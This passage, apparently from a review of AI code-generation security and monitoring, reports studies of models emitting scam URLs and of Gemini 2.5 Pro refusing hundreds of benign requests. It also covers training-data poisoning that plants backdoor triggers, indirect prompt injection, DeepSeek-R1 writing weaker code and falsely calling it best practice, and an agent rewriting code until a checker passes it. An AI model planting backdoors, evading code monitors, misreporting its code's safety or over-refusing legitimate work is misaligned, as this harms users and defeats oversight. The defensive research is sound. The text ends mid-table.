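Three models wrote about 265,000 requests, and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) answered them with about 1.06 million programs. Across the twelve pairings of a request writer and a code writer, an average of 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address, with rates ranging from 3.19% to 5.94%. In the four pairings repeated at a higher temperature of 0.8, which makes output more varied, the rates were between 4.19% and 5.09%.

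The rate in everyday programming is probably far lower than 4.24%, but no study described here has measured it. The researchers told the request-writing models to produce prompts that would steer a model to one specific scam page, with several keywords from that page, and developers don't normally write requests that way. However, the study counts only addresses, so it misses any other kind of malicious code.

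For 3,150 requests, all four models wrote a malicious program, but 1,991 of those requests named a known scam site or its domain. A model that repeats an address from the request is copying it, much as an assistant copies a key from an open file. The other 1,159 requests named no such site, so they are better evidence that models have learned scams from their training data.

The four models all produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains but only 1,119 of the same complete addresses. Chen and colleagues attribute the shared domains to the public web, where all the developers collect training text. Requests that name a domain must also account for some of the overlap. The smaller overlap in addresses suggests that models reproduce a scam's domain more reliably than its exact pages and fabricate the rest of the address.

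The researchers assembled a harder test, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the requests that all four models had failed. Three people checked all 1,159 requests without a scam address and 400 randomly chosen requests with one, and removed 182 that weren't really coding requests. Of the remaining 1,377, 342 contain a scam address and 1,035 don't. Slightly more than half concern cryptocurrency and related technology. Seven models released in 2025 then answered all 1,377 requests.

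| Model | Malicious, all requests | Refused | Malicious, completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

The range of 12.9% to 47.3% is even further from a natural base rate than the 4.24%, because Chen and colleagues kept only requests on which four other models had already failed. They describe the results as stress-test rates. The results do show that newer models from six companies still produce such addresses, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's training data.

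These requests were included only if GPT-4o had failed on them, but when the researchers ran them again in November 2025, it failed on only about half. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. The selection may also explain part of the drop, because a hosted model's answers can vary between runs and some of the original failures will have been due to chance.

### Refusals and guardrails

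Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest malicious rate largely because it refused 40% of the requests. When it wrote a program, it included a malicious address almost as often as GPT-5, which refused fewer than 2%. On the 637 requests that all seven models answered with code, Gemini's rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

Gemini's filter stopped about half of the requests that named a scam site, which is defensible, but it also stopped 380 of the 1,035 that didn't. The reviewers had judged all of these to be normal coding requests. A developer who meets that many refusals may well switch to a more permissive assistant. GPT-5's rate is distorted in the same way, though less, because for 126 requests the model failed to complete a program and usually wrote paragraphs of text instead.

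Chen and colleagues also tested guardrails, separate models or services that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, with a safety model from the same company, caught eight malicious programs in all, between 0% and 0.7% of those written by each assistant, even though the researchers had added "use of scam API/website" to its list of unsafe categories. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.43%. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests, although the reviewers had found nothing wrong with them.

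General guardrails classify text by its meaning. They can detect a threat or a burglary plan from its wording, but a program that calls a scam service looks just like one that calls a legitimate service. The only difference is who owns the address, which the code doesn't show.

Access to a search engine helped more. When GPT-4o could search the web and was told to return a warning instead of the code if any address in its program was unsafe, the malicious rate fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. The model still had to judge each site from what it found, and scammers write pages that make their sites look honest.

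Chen and colleagues recommend a reference check instead, which would extract every address from the generated code and look it up before the user sees the program. As far as they knew, no provider of these models did this. Their data can't show how well it would work, because the three detection services decided what counted as malicious, and a monitor that used the same services would catch every case in the study. In practice, a new scam is online for a while before anyone lists it. The researchers reported previously unlisted domains they had found in their tests, and the maintainers of one of the two original lists confirmed and added 62 of them.

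### Deliberately poisoned training data

The wallet scammers had published documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. The documentation's wording closely matched the trader's request for a way to buy tokens from pump.fun on Solana. Such pages also attract human developers, so they don't prove that the scammers were trying to influence a language model. Data poisoning involves that intent, because the attacker adds text to a model's training data specifically to change how the model behaves.

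Schuster and colleagues showed in 2021 that poisoned training files could make the code completion models of the time suggest insecure code in contexts the attacker chose, as Chen and colleagues recount. A later attack by Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) was harder to spot because it placed the poison in comments and left out the most suspicious parts of the insecure code.

It was less clear whether anyone could poison a large model, which trains on far more text. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

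Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing how improbable the model's text was, per token, with and without the trigger.

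The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but it didn't work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length, so the attack takes far fewer documents than the earlier assumption implied. It also gets no harder as developers add more clean data, at least for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

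In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers taught one existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned others to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

These backdoors made models produce gibberish, not insecure code. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without the extra training that more complex behaviour often needs. Anthropic says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, it is unclear whether the method would extend to insecure code, and earlier studies suggest that such attacks are much harder.

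Exploitable flaws should be harder to plant through poisoning than gibberish, because a useful flaw has to sit inside code that otherwise works and appear in the kind of program the attacker wants to break into. Schuster and colleagues showed that poisoning can do this in a code model, and Souly and colleagues showed that a larger training set doesn't dilute a simple backdoor. Nobody has yet made a current assistant write exploitable code by poisoning its training data with 250 documents.

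If somebody made a model write bad code only when a trigger appears, ordinary testing before release would probably miss it, because the model behaves normally until then. A monitor that checks the output while the assistant is in use can catch the bad code without any information about the trigger, if it recognises the code as bad.

### Instructions and false information in what the assistant reads

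An attacker can also influence a model after training, through the material it reads while working. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or project description, and the assistant treats them as part of its task, as agents did in the HalluSquatting tests.

An attacker can mislead an assistant with false information alone, without giving it instructions, and this may be what happened in the wallet case. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that a screenshot of the conversation shows a list of sources, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web before it recommended the scam service. Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of what models absorb in training, but if the editor is right, ChatGPT found the scam by searching the web during the conversation.

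The two explanations need different fixes. Cleaning the training data would not stop the assistant from finding a scam page through a search, and filtering search results would not remove an address that the model has memorised. Looking up the addresses in the finished code covers both cases, because the check doesn't depend on where an address came from.

Hidden instructions are harder to deal with than a bad address because they can be for anything the assistant can write. A monitor that receives only the output has to detect the resulting flaw there, but one that also receives what the assistant read can search that material for commands addressed to the assistant. Models are also getting better at resisting hidden instructions, at least according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). But there is little public evidence on how often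 these instructions lead to insecure code in real projects, as opposed to commands that an agent runs immediately.

### Irrelevant context that changes the code

The quality of generated code can also depend on details unrelated to the task. The security company CrowdStrike tested this on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions. Some versions named a type of customer, such as a bank, and some added a politically sensitive detail, such as a location in Tibet. The researchers ran each version of each task five times on the raw model, without the filters in DeepSeek's app.

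Without any such detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the instructions stated that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50% because it measures the change relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

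That comparison alone is fairly weak. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable ones, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, chance would produce one or two gaps of this size among the other 120 versions. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant but doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The grader was also a language model, which agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85, so its errors could account for some of the gap if they weren't evenly spread across versions.

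The pattern across versions is more convincing than any single figure. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) all led to less secure code, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed the same bias more strongly. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail.

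In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. In one case, the model produced a working site with a sign-up form, password storage and an administrator's page, but no login check, so any visitor could open that page and see the users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

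CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate these words with something bad, and that this association affected the code it writes. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, didn't test this explanation, and its study covers only one family of models from early 2025.

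In another example, when asked for payment code for a bank in Tibet, the model hard-coded secret values, handled the customer's data unsafely and produced PHP that wouldn't run. It then wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". Without the mention of Tibet, the same request produced a secure program. A monitor should therefore ignore an assistant's claims about its own code. It also doesn't need to identify which word in the prompt caused the flaw, because a hard-coded secret or a missing login check is the same flaw whatever the cause.

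## Checking code for unsafe behaviour before it runs

A monitor can find a hard-coded password by reading the code. But judging whether code is safe often requires predicting what it will do when it runs, and no program can do that correctly in every case.

No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is safe to run. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes, and then delete the user's files. This program is dangerous only if the search ends. Nobody knows whether it does, because the answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or refute since 1742. A perfect safety checker would have to settle it too. More generally, a checker that could tell for any program whether the last line ever runs could also tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing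 proved in 1936 that no program can do this. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every yes-or-no question about what a program does, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

A checker can always determine simple facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `eval`, just as it can check whether a package name exists on PyPI. But many harmless files contain `eval`, so the result is only a rough guide to safety.

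A checker that passes only code it can prove safe will raise false alarms, and one that flags only code it can prove dangerous will miss some attacks. Most real checkers make both kinds of error. But the theorem doesn't limit how often a checker can be right. Very few useful programs depend on Goldbach's conjecture, and a checker could reject those that do. Most of the errors researchers measure have more ordinary causes, such as a missing rule or a file the checker never received.

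### One database query, three checkers

Suppose an assistant writes this function to look up a user by email address:

```python
def find_user(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

It works for ordinary addresses. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the address and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then returns every user for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. This is SQL injection. In the safe version, the program sends the command and the address separately, so the database never treats the address as a command:

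```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

A pattern rule could flag any line that joins a string beginning with `SELECT` to a variable with a plus sign. Semgrep, a widely used tool of this kind, matches the structure of the code as well as its characters, so extra spaces make no difference. The rule catches the function above, but the assistant could just as well have written:

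```python
query = "".join(["SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '", email, "'"])
```

This line has the same flaw but no plus sign, so the rule misses it. The rule also raises a false alarm on `"SELECT * FROM " + TABLE` if `TABLE` is a fixed name that no visitor can change.

Data-flow analysis handles both cases correctly because it follows values through the program. The analyser has a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program (such as a web form), and a list of sinks, where that data can do damage (here, `db.execute`). It flags any path from a source to a sink where nothing makes the data safe. GitHub's CodeQL can work this way. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL turns source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs, then runs a query for each type of weakness.

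This method fails when part of the path lies outside what the analyser tracks. The application might save the address to a file, and a separate nightly job might read the file and call `find_user`. An analyser that counts only web requests as sources would treat the address as trusted. Code completions cause a similar problem when the assistant writes the function before anyone has written the web form, because the analyser then has a sink but no source.

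The third method is to have a second language model review the code. Given both files, the model may well notice that the nightly job handles text from visitors, although nobody wrote a rule for that. It needs instructions to review code for security; general moderation filters let through over 90% of the malicious programs in the Scam2Prompt tests. Text that the other two methods ignore can mislead a model, such as the comment `# email already checked by the login service` above a function whose input nobody has checked. An attacker can write such a comment on purpose. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which misleading comments, and even variable names, swayed models that were judging code.

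A program that uses the safe version of the query can still be insecure. If any visitor can call `find_user`, they can read any user's record. The flaw is a missing permission check, as with the unstated ownership rules in LSCBench. Patterns and data-flow rules therefore have nothing to flag, and a model reviewer has to guess who is supposed to see the records.

### CodeShield and the time available

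An inline suggestion has to appear within a fraction of a second, which rules out most thorough checks. Meta's CodeShield, an open-source analyser for generated code, therefore checks code in two layers. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as light pattern matching and static analysis that takes about 60 milliseconds. Code flagged there goes to a more thorough layer, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's production systems, the first layer is enough for about 90% of inputs, with a total delay of under 70 milliseconds, while the other 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds.

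The second layer checks only the code that the first layer flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a flaw that the first layer missed. If the first layer had no rule for `join`, the second version of the query would pass in under 70 milliseconds.

Meta reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for CodeShield, which means it missed about one in five insecure completions in the test. The test comes from CyberSecEval 3, Meta's own benchmark. People labelled only 50 model-written completions in each of several languages, so the results for any single language are rough. Chennabasappa and colleagues also acknowledge that CodeShield can miss flaws that depend on context, and a test made of separate completions probably contains few of those.

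In one of Meta's examples, an agent copies an unsafe query from a popular web post, CodeShield rejects the patch, and the agent revises it until it passes. The agent is supposed to switch to the safe form, but replacing the plus sign with `join` could also get the patch through. An agent that keeps revising until CodeShield accepts the patch may find such a rewrite by accident, so a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first.

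Other companies sell tools that check generated code, but there is less public evidence that they work. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) announces a filter for malicious code in model outputs that covers seven languages, including Python and JavaScript. It gives no figures for misses or false alarms, so it doesn't show how well the filter works.

### Static analysers on AI-written code

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates than Meta did, though with different tools. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) examined 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task invited one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task and almost always agreed. The reviewers judged 39% of the programs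 vulnerable.

CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Semgrep found 54%, but only 52% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Together they found about 58%, only 4 percentage points more than Semgrep alone, because both tools flagged the same 30%. When only programs flagged by both tools are counted, 76% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, but 70% of the vulnerable programs were missed.

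Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same share as the human reviewers (61%), because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A study that uses Semgrep alone to measure how often a model writes insecure code could therefore report a believable rate while misclassifying many of the programs.

These results aren't directly comparable with CodeShield's. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised each program, which presumably removed the most obvious flaws and left the harder ones. Firouzi and Ghafari also credited the tools only for finding the weakness each task was about, and used only one model and mainly Python tasks. Still, 34% is a low recall for a tool that many researchers use to decide whether generated code is secure.

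Neither tool flagged one program that was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages at example.com. The program tested each address against a pattern, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` might pass. A browser treats `example.com` in that address as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o frequently offered the code as secure, but it found and fixed the flaw when the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks".

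Analysers also differ in which problems they report. In an example from *PurpCode* (2025), CodeQL flagged a variable but missed a flaw that could let an attacker exhaust the program's resources. Amazon's analyser, CodeGuru, detected the flaw.

### Language models as reviewers

In early 2025, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview of Copilot's review feature on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of known flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. In a short SQL injection example, it corrected the spelling but missed the injection. It made no comments on one JavaScript project, but made seven when asked to review it again. Some submissions contained around 1,000 files, far more than a normal pull request, but size doesn't explain why Copilot missed the injection in the short example. Model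 reviewers have improved a lot since this test.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real code changes that introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model received the change, its description and the rest of the project's code, with no hint about the flaw. A model got credit only if it correctly explained the cause of the flaw. The last row of the table shows the result for one of the models when used with OpenAI's Codex Security, a plugin for reviewing changes.

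| Reviewer | Flaws found | Minutes per change | Estimated cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 12.6 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.3 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 20.8 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 1.4 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 5.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 2.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 2.7 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 11.5 | $3.33 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | 7.3 | $3.74 |

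The differences among the top four models aren't statistically significant, so the choice between them depends mostly on time and cost. Even the fastest takes over a minute, about a thousand times as long as CodeShield's first layer. That delay is acceptable for a pull request but too long for an inline suggestion.

GPT-6 sol found all but four of the flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had found, plus 58 more. Codex Security made GPT-5.6 sol worse, mainly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent, the Defending Code harness, raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 percentage points on the changes it completed, at about ten times the typical cost.

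A second reviewer from another company adds limited protection because the models tend to miss the same flaws. All eight models missed 23 flaws, when almost none would have escaped all of them if their mistakes were independent. Most of the 23 were errors in a program's logic. The models found about half of all logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of memory errors.

SecPRBench doesn't measure precision. A model's other warnings may be false or may be about real flaws that nobody has recorded. The benchmark's code changes are in C, C++ and Rust, and they come from real project histories, not from AI assistants. The evidence for assistants' code is weaker. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used Claude Code to review AI-written scripts and found subtle problems such as incomplete validation, but it cautions that such a review is no substitute for formal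 static analysis or expert review.

### Right to block, wrong about the reason

In 68% of the misses on SecPRBench, the model had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that it had already released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four claimed that the program failed to release the memory, and the GPT models called the flaw a logic error.

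A wrong diagnosis can still stop a dangerous change, but the developer may then fix the wrong thing and merge the flaw in the next version. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real project. A change let users supply the identifier of a past run, but the program never checked that the run belonged to the user's own project. A reviewer blocked the change because of how the browser displayed secrets, and fixing that would have left every project's runs open to outsiders.

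Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. It blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but identified the flaw in only 16. For 14 of the changes, the flaw was a missing check, like the missing permission check in `find_user`. CodeRabbit blocked nine of those and gave the right reason for three. In seven cases, the evidence was outside the changed files, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws. CodeQL's standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 changes and found none of the target flaws.

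The researchers' own reviewer, PRGuard, collects related code from across the project before any model reads the change. One model call then proposes possible flaws, and a separate call checks each one against the code. With a DeepSeek model, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 changes and identified 22 flaws, including nine of the 14 missing checks. This comparison favours PRGuard, because a version with a different model had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. PRGuard's diagnoses were better, but it also raised false alarms, blocking four or five of 50 repaired changes, depending on the model.

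### Datadog's search for malicious changes

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses a language model to look for malicious code changes rather than accidental flaws. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the system, BewAIre, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It classifies each change as benign or malicious and explains any alarm to the company's security engineers. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, too many for anyone to check them all for signs of an attack.

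Lamb and colleagues give the example of the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used component for automated builds. The attacker added a script that read secrets from the build machine's memory and printed them in the log. The link to the script was encoded in Base64, which makes text look like random characters. BewAIre flagged the change and described what the script did. A pattern rule could have flagged the Base64, but many harmless files contain it too.

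These are Datadog's own figures:

- an accuracy above 99.3% on several hundred labelled pull requests, with a balanced accuracy above 93.5%
- a false positive rate of 0.03%, down from over 10% in early prototypes
- detection of every malicious commit linked to known npm attacks in the company's own collection

The first figure is not very informative because harmless changes far outnumber malicious ones, so a system that passed everything would also score well. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes that the system catches and the share of harmless changes that it passes. If BewAIre passed every harmless change, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% would mean that it caught 87% of the malicious ones. It may therefore have missed up to 13% of them.

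At 10,000 changes a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.03% would mean about three false alarms, compared with about 1,000 from the early prototypes. A test on a few hundred changes can't establish a rate that low, so the figure presumably comes from the months BewAIre spent running on Datadog's real code while engineers checked each alarm. The npm result is less informative about future attacks, because those attacks were already public and the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

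BewAIre splits very large changes into pieces, has the model judge each piece, and gives the whole change the most severe of those verdicts. Without this step, the model's judgement got worse as changes grew, and attackers like to hide code in huge updates. But judging the pieces separately can miss an attack spread across them. If one piece reads a password and another sends a variable to an outside server, each looks less suspicious alone than the two do together. The system also checks changes that developers have already merged, so an engineer may be alerted only after malicious code has entered the main version.

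### What runs by default

Besides the CodeQL, package and secret checks, GitHub's coding agent runs the project's tests and gets a review from Copilot's code review feature. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the security checks are free and on by default, but a repository's administrators can switch any of them off, for instance if CodeQL takes too long on their project. A check's speed can therefore affect whether it runs, even when no developer is waiting for the result.

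GitHub's checks cover Claude and Codex only when these agents work inside GitHub repositories, not when a developer runs them on a local machine. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer security reviews, but OpenAI's Codex Security is a plugin and Anthropic's Defending Code is a reference harness that a team has to set up, so neither protects a developer who doesn't know about it.

### Running the code in a sandbox

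A monitor can observe what code does by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to real files or accounts, and recording which files the program opens, which addresses it contacts and which other programs it starts. Disguising the code doesn't help an attacker much against this method. The tj-actions script had to read another program's memory to steal anything, and a sandbox set up like the build machine could have recorded that however the script was encoded. A monitor could also have given the scam script from November 2024 a worthless wallet key and recorded the script sending it to a stranger's server.

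The monitor observes only what happens in that run. Malicious code can behave normally until a certain date, or until it detects signs that it is on a company's real server. The Goldbach program would also pass, because after an hour in the sandbox it would still be checking even numbers and every file would still be there.

Insecure code is harder to catch this way than malicious code, because it does nothing unusual until somebody attacks it. Given an ordinary email address, the first version of `find_user` correctly returns one user. The monitor has to supply the attack, and to do that it must guess what input will work.

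Even a known flaw can be difficult to confirm by running the code. To validate SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on each project before the flawed change, after it, and after the repair. The attack had to succeed on the flawed version and fail on the other two. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed automatic checks, mostly of this kind. People had to judge the other 48, some because the flaw depended on the exact timing of events and some because the old version would no longer run properly.

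Network access is another difficulty. If the sandbox blocks all connections, a malicious program may stop with an error before it does anything suspicious. If the sandbox allows them, the program can attack someone else's server or send out whatever data it finds. A common compromise is to connect the program to fake services that accept and record everything it sends. The monitor also has to install the program's packages in the sandbox first, and the installation itself may run an attacker's code.

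A person or model reviewing the code can catch some of what a sandbox misses. For example, a line that sends a password only after 1 January does nothing in a December test, but a reviewer can see the date in the code and question it.

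## The model's own uncertainty as a warning sign

The checks described so far examine the text an assistant wrote, what the code does when it runs, or an outside record. A monitor with access to the model can also use the probabilities the model computed while writing. Reading them takes almost no extra computation. It also doesn't depend on a public list, so it could help with strings that nobody can look up, such as API keys.

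### Three measures of confidence

As a simplified example, suppose a model is partway through writing a key and has only four tokens to choose from, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

Token probability is the probability of the token that ends up in the text. It is 0.5 if the decoding procedure picks the most likely token and 0.125 if sampling draws the last one.

The gap between the two likeliest tokens is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, whichever token the procedure picks.

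Predictive entropy takes in all four probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 0.125\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

It is zero when the model is certain and, with four tokens, reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all are equally likely.

| Probabilities | Highest token probability | Gap | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 bits |
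| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 bits |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 bits |

Character entropy applies the same formula to the characters of the finished string. A memorised Google key has high character entropy but low predictive entropy, because the model has stored what comes next.

A monitor then has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. Averaging can hide the token that matters. If a line has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.05, the geometric mean is still 0.85, while the minimum is 0.05. A package name often goes wrong at a single token, so the minimum seems the better choice. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found the same for whole programs. Of the five scores they computed from a single run, the one based on the model's least certain token best predicted wrong code in 12 of 15 comparisons.

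### Real and invented keys

Nie and colleagues measured token probabilities in the keys that StarCoder2-15B, an open code model from 2024, wrote when given 2,400 unfinished code files. They counted a key as real if the provider's service accepted it or if a search found it on GitHub somewhere other than in a usage example. They compared 311 real keys with 311 fabricated ones. Each group had 100 Google API keys, 100 test keys for Stripe, 100 identifiers for Tencent's cloud service and 11 Google OAuth identifiers.

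The first five or so tokens of a real key tended to have low probabilities. They then rose quickly, and in real Google keys they were above 0.9 by the tenth token. Presumably several stored keys are possible at first, or none fits, and a few characters are enough to determine which is the case. In fabricated keys the probabilities stayed scattered, and many were between 0 and 0.9 at the tenth token. The gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens was also larger in real keys. Both differences were statistically significant for all four types of key.

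The model also wrote real keys in fewer steps, because their tokens usually held several characters, while it often wrote fabricated keys one character at a time. Some fabricated keys fell into a loop, as in `AIzaSyA2-2-2-2`. A loop can make each next token easy to predict, so a monitor that used only token probability might mistake such a key for a memorised one. A monitor can detect the loop by also checking whether the key's character entropy falls.

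A significant difference between averages doesn't show how many keys a threshold would misclassify. The labels are also imperfect because, as in the 2023 test of Copilot, some keys counted as fabricated may have come from files that their owners later deleted. Keys still on GitHub may be the widely copied ones, which models memorise best, so a key that appeared only once in the training data might be generated with less certainty. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on a current model or on one that developers had trained to decline.

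If the pattern holds, low confidence in a string formatted like a key suggests that the model invented it, and high confidence suggests a leak, so no single threshold can catch both. A monitor that flags only uncertain output, as most work on hallucination recommends, would miss the keys that open a stranger's account. A better monitor would first find key-like strings by their format and then use the probabilities to sort them. If the probabilities are scattered, the developer probably has a useless string to replace. If they are steadily high, the key may belong to somebody, unless it is a sample from documentation or a copy from the prompt. The monitor can search the prompt to check for a copy.

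This sorting doesn't work for passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password in 18 of Irregular's 50 runs, so the whole string had a probability of about 0.36. Over 8 to 16 tokens, that averages roughly 0.88 to 0.94 per token, which makes the password look memorised even though the model made it up.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Low token probability is a warning sign when the likely alternatives mean different things. A model may also split probability between options that are equally fine, such as single and double quotation marks, or `user` and `customer` as a variable name.

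Semantic entropy tries to isolate that kind of doubt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with sampling turned on.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about France's capital.
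3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescales the totals to sum to one and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

If probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version works about as well. Package names are easy to group because two names either match or don't. If seven of ten answers recommend `react-codeshift`, two `react-codemod` and one `jscodeshift`, the discrete semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits. If ten runs produce ten different Google keys, the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

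The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested it on trivia, biology and simple mathematics, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers.

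The original way of grouping answers uses a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and it fails on code. When Bouchard and colleagues tested it on 1,711 programming problems with five models from OpenAI and Google, it put nearly all the programs in one group, regardless of what the programs did. They replaced the small model with a large one that judges whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs, and called the resulting measure functional entropy. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. The second row also includes a close variant of semantic entropy that counts the groups.

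| Method | Extra programs to generate | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the least certain token | none | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, original grouping | 10 | 0.50–0.53, once 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional entropy | 10 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

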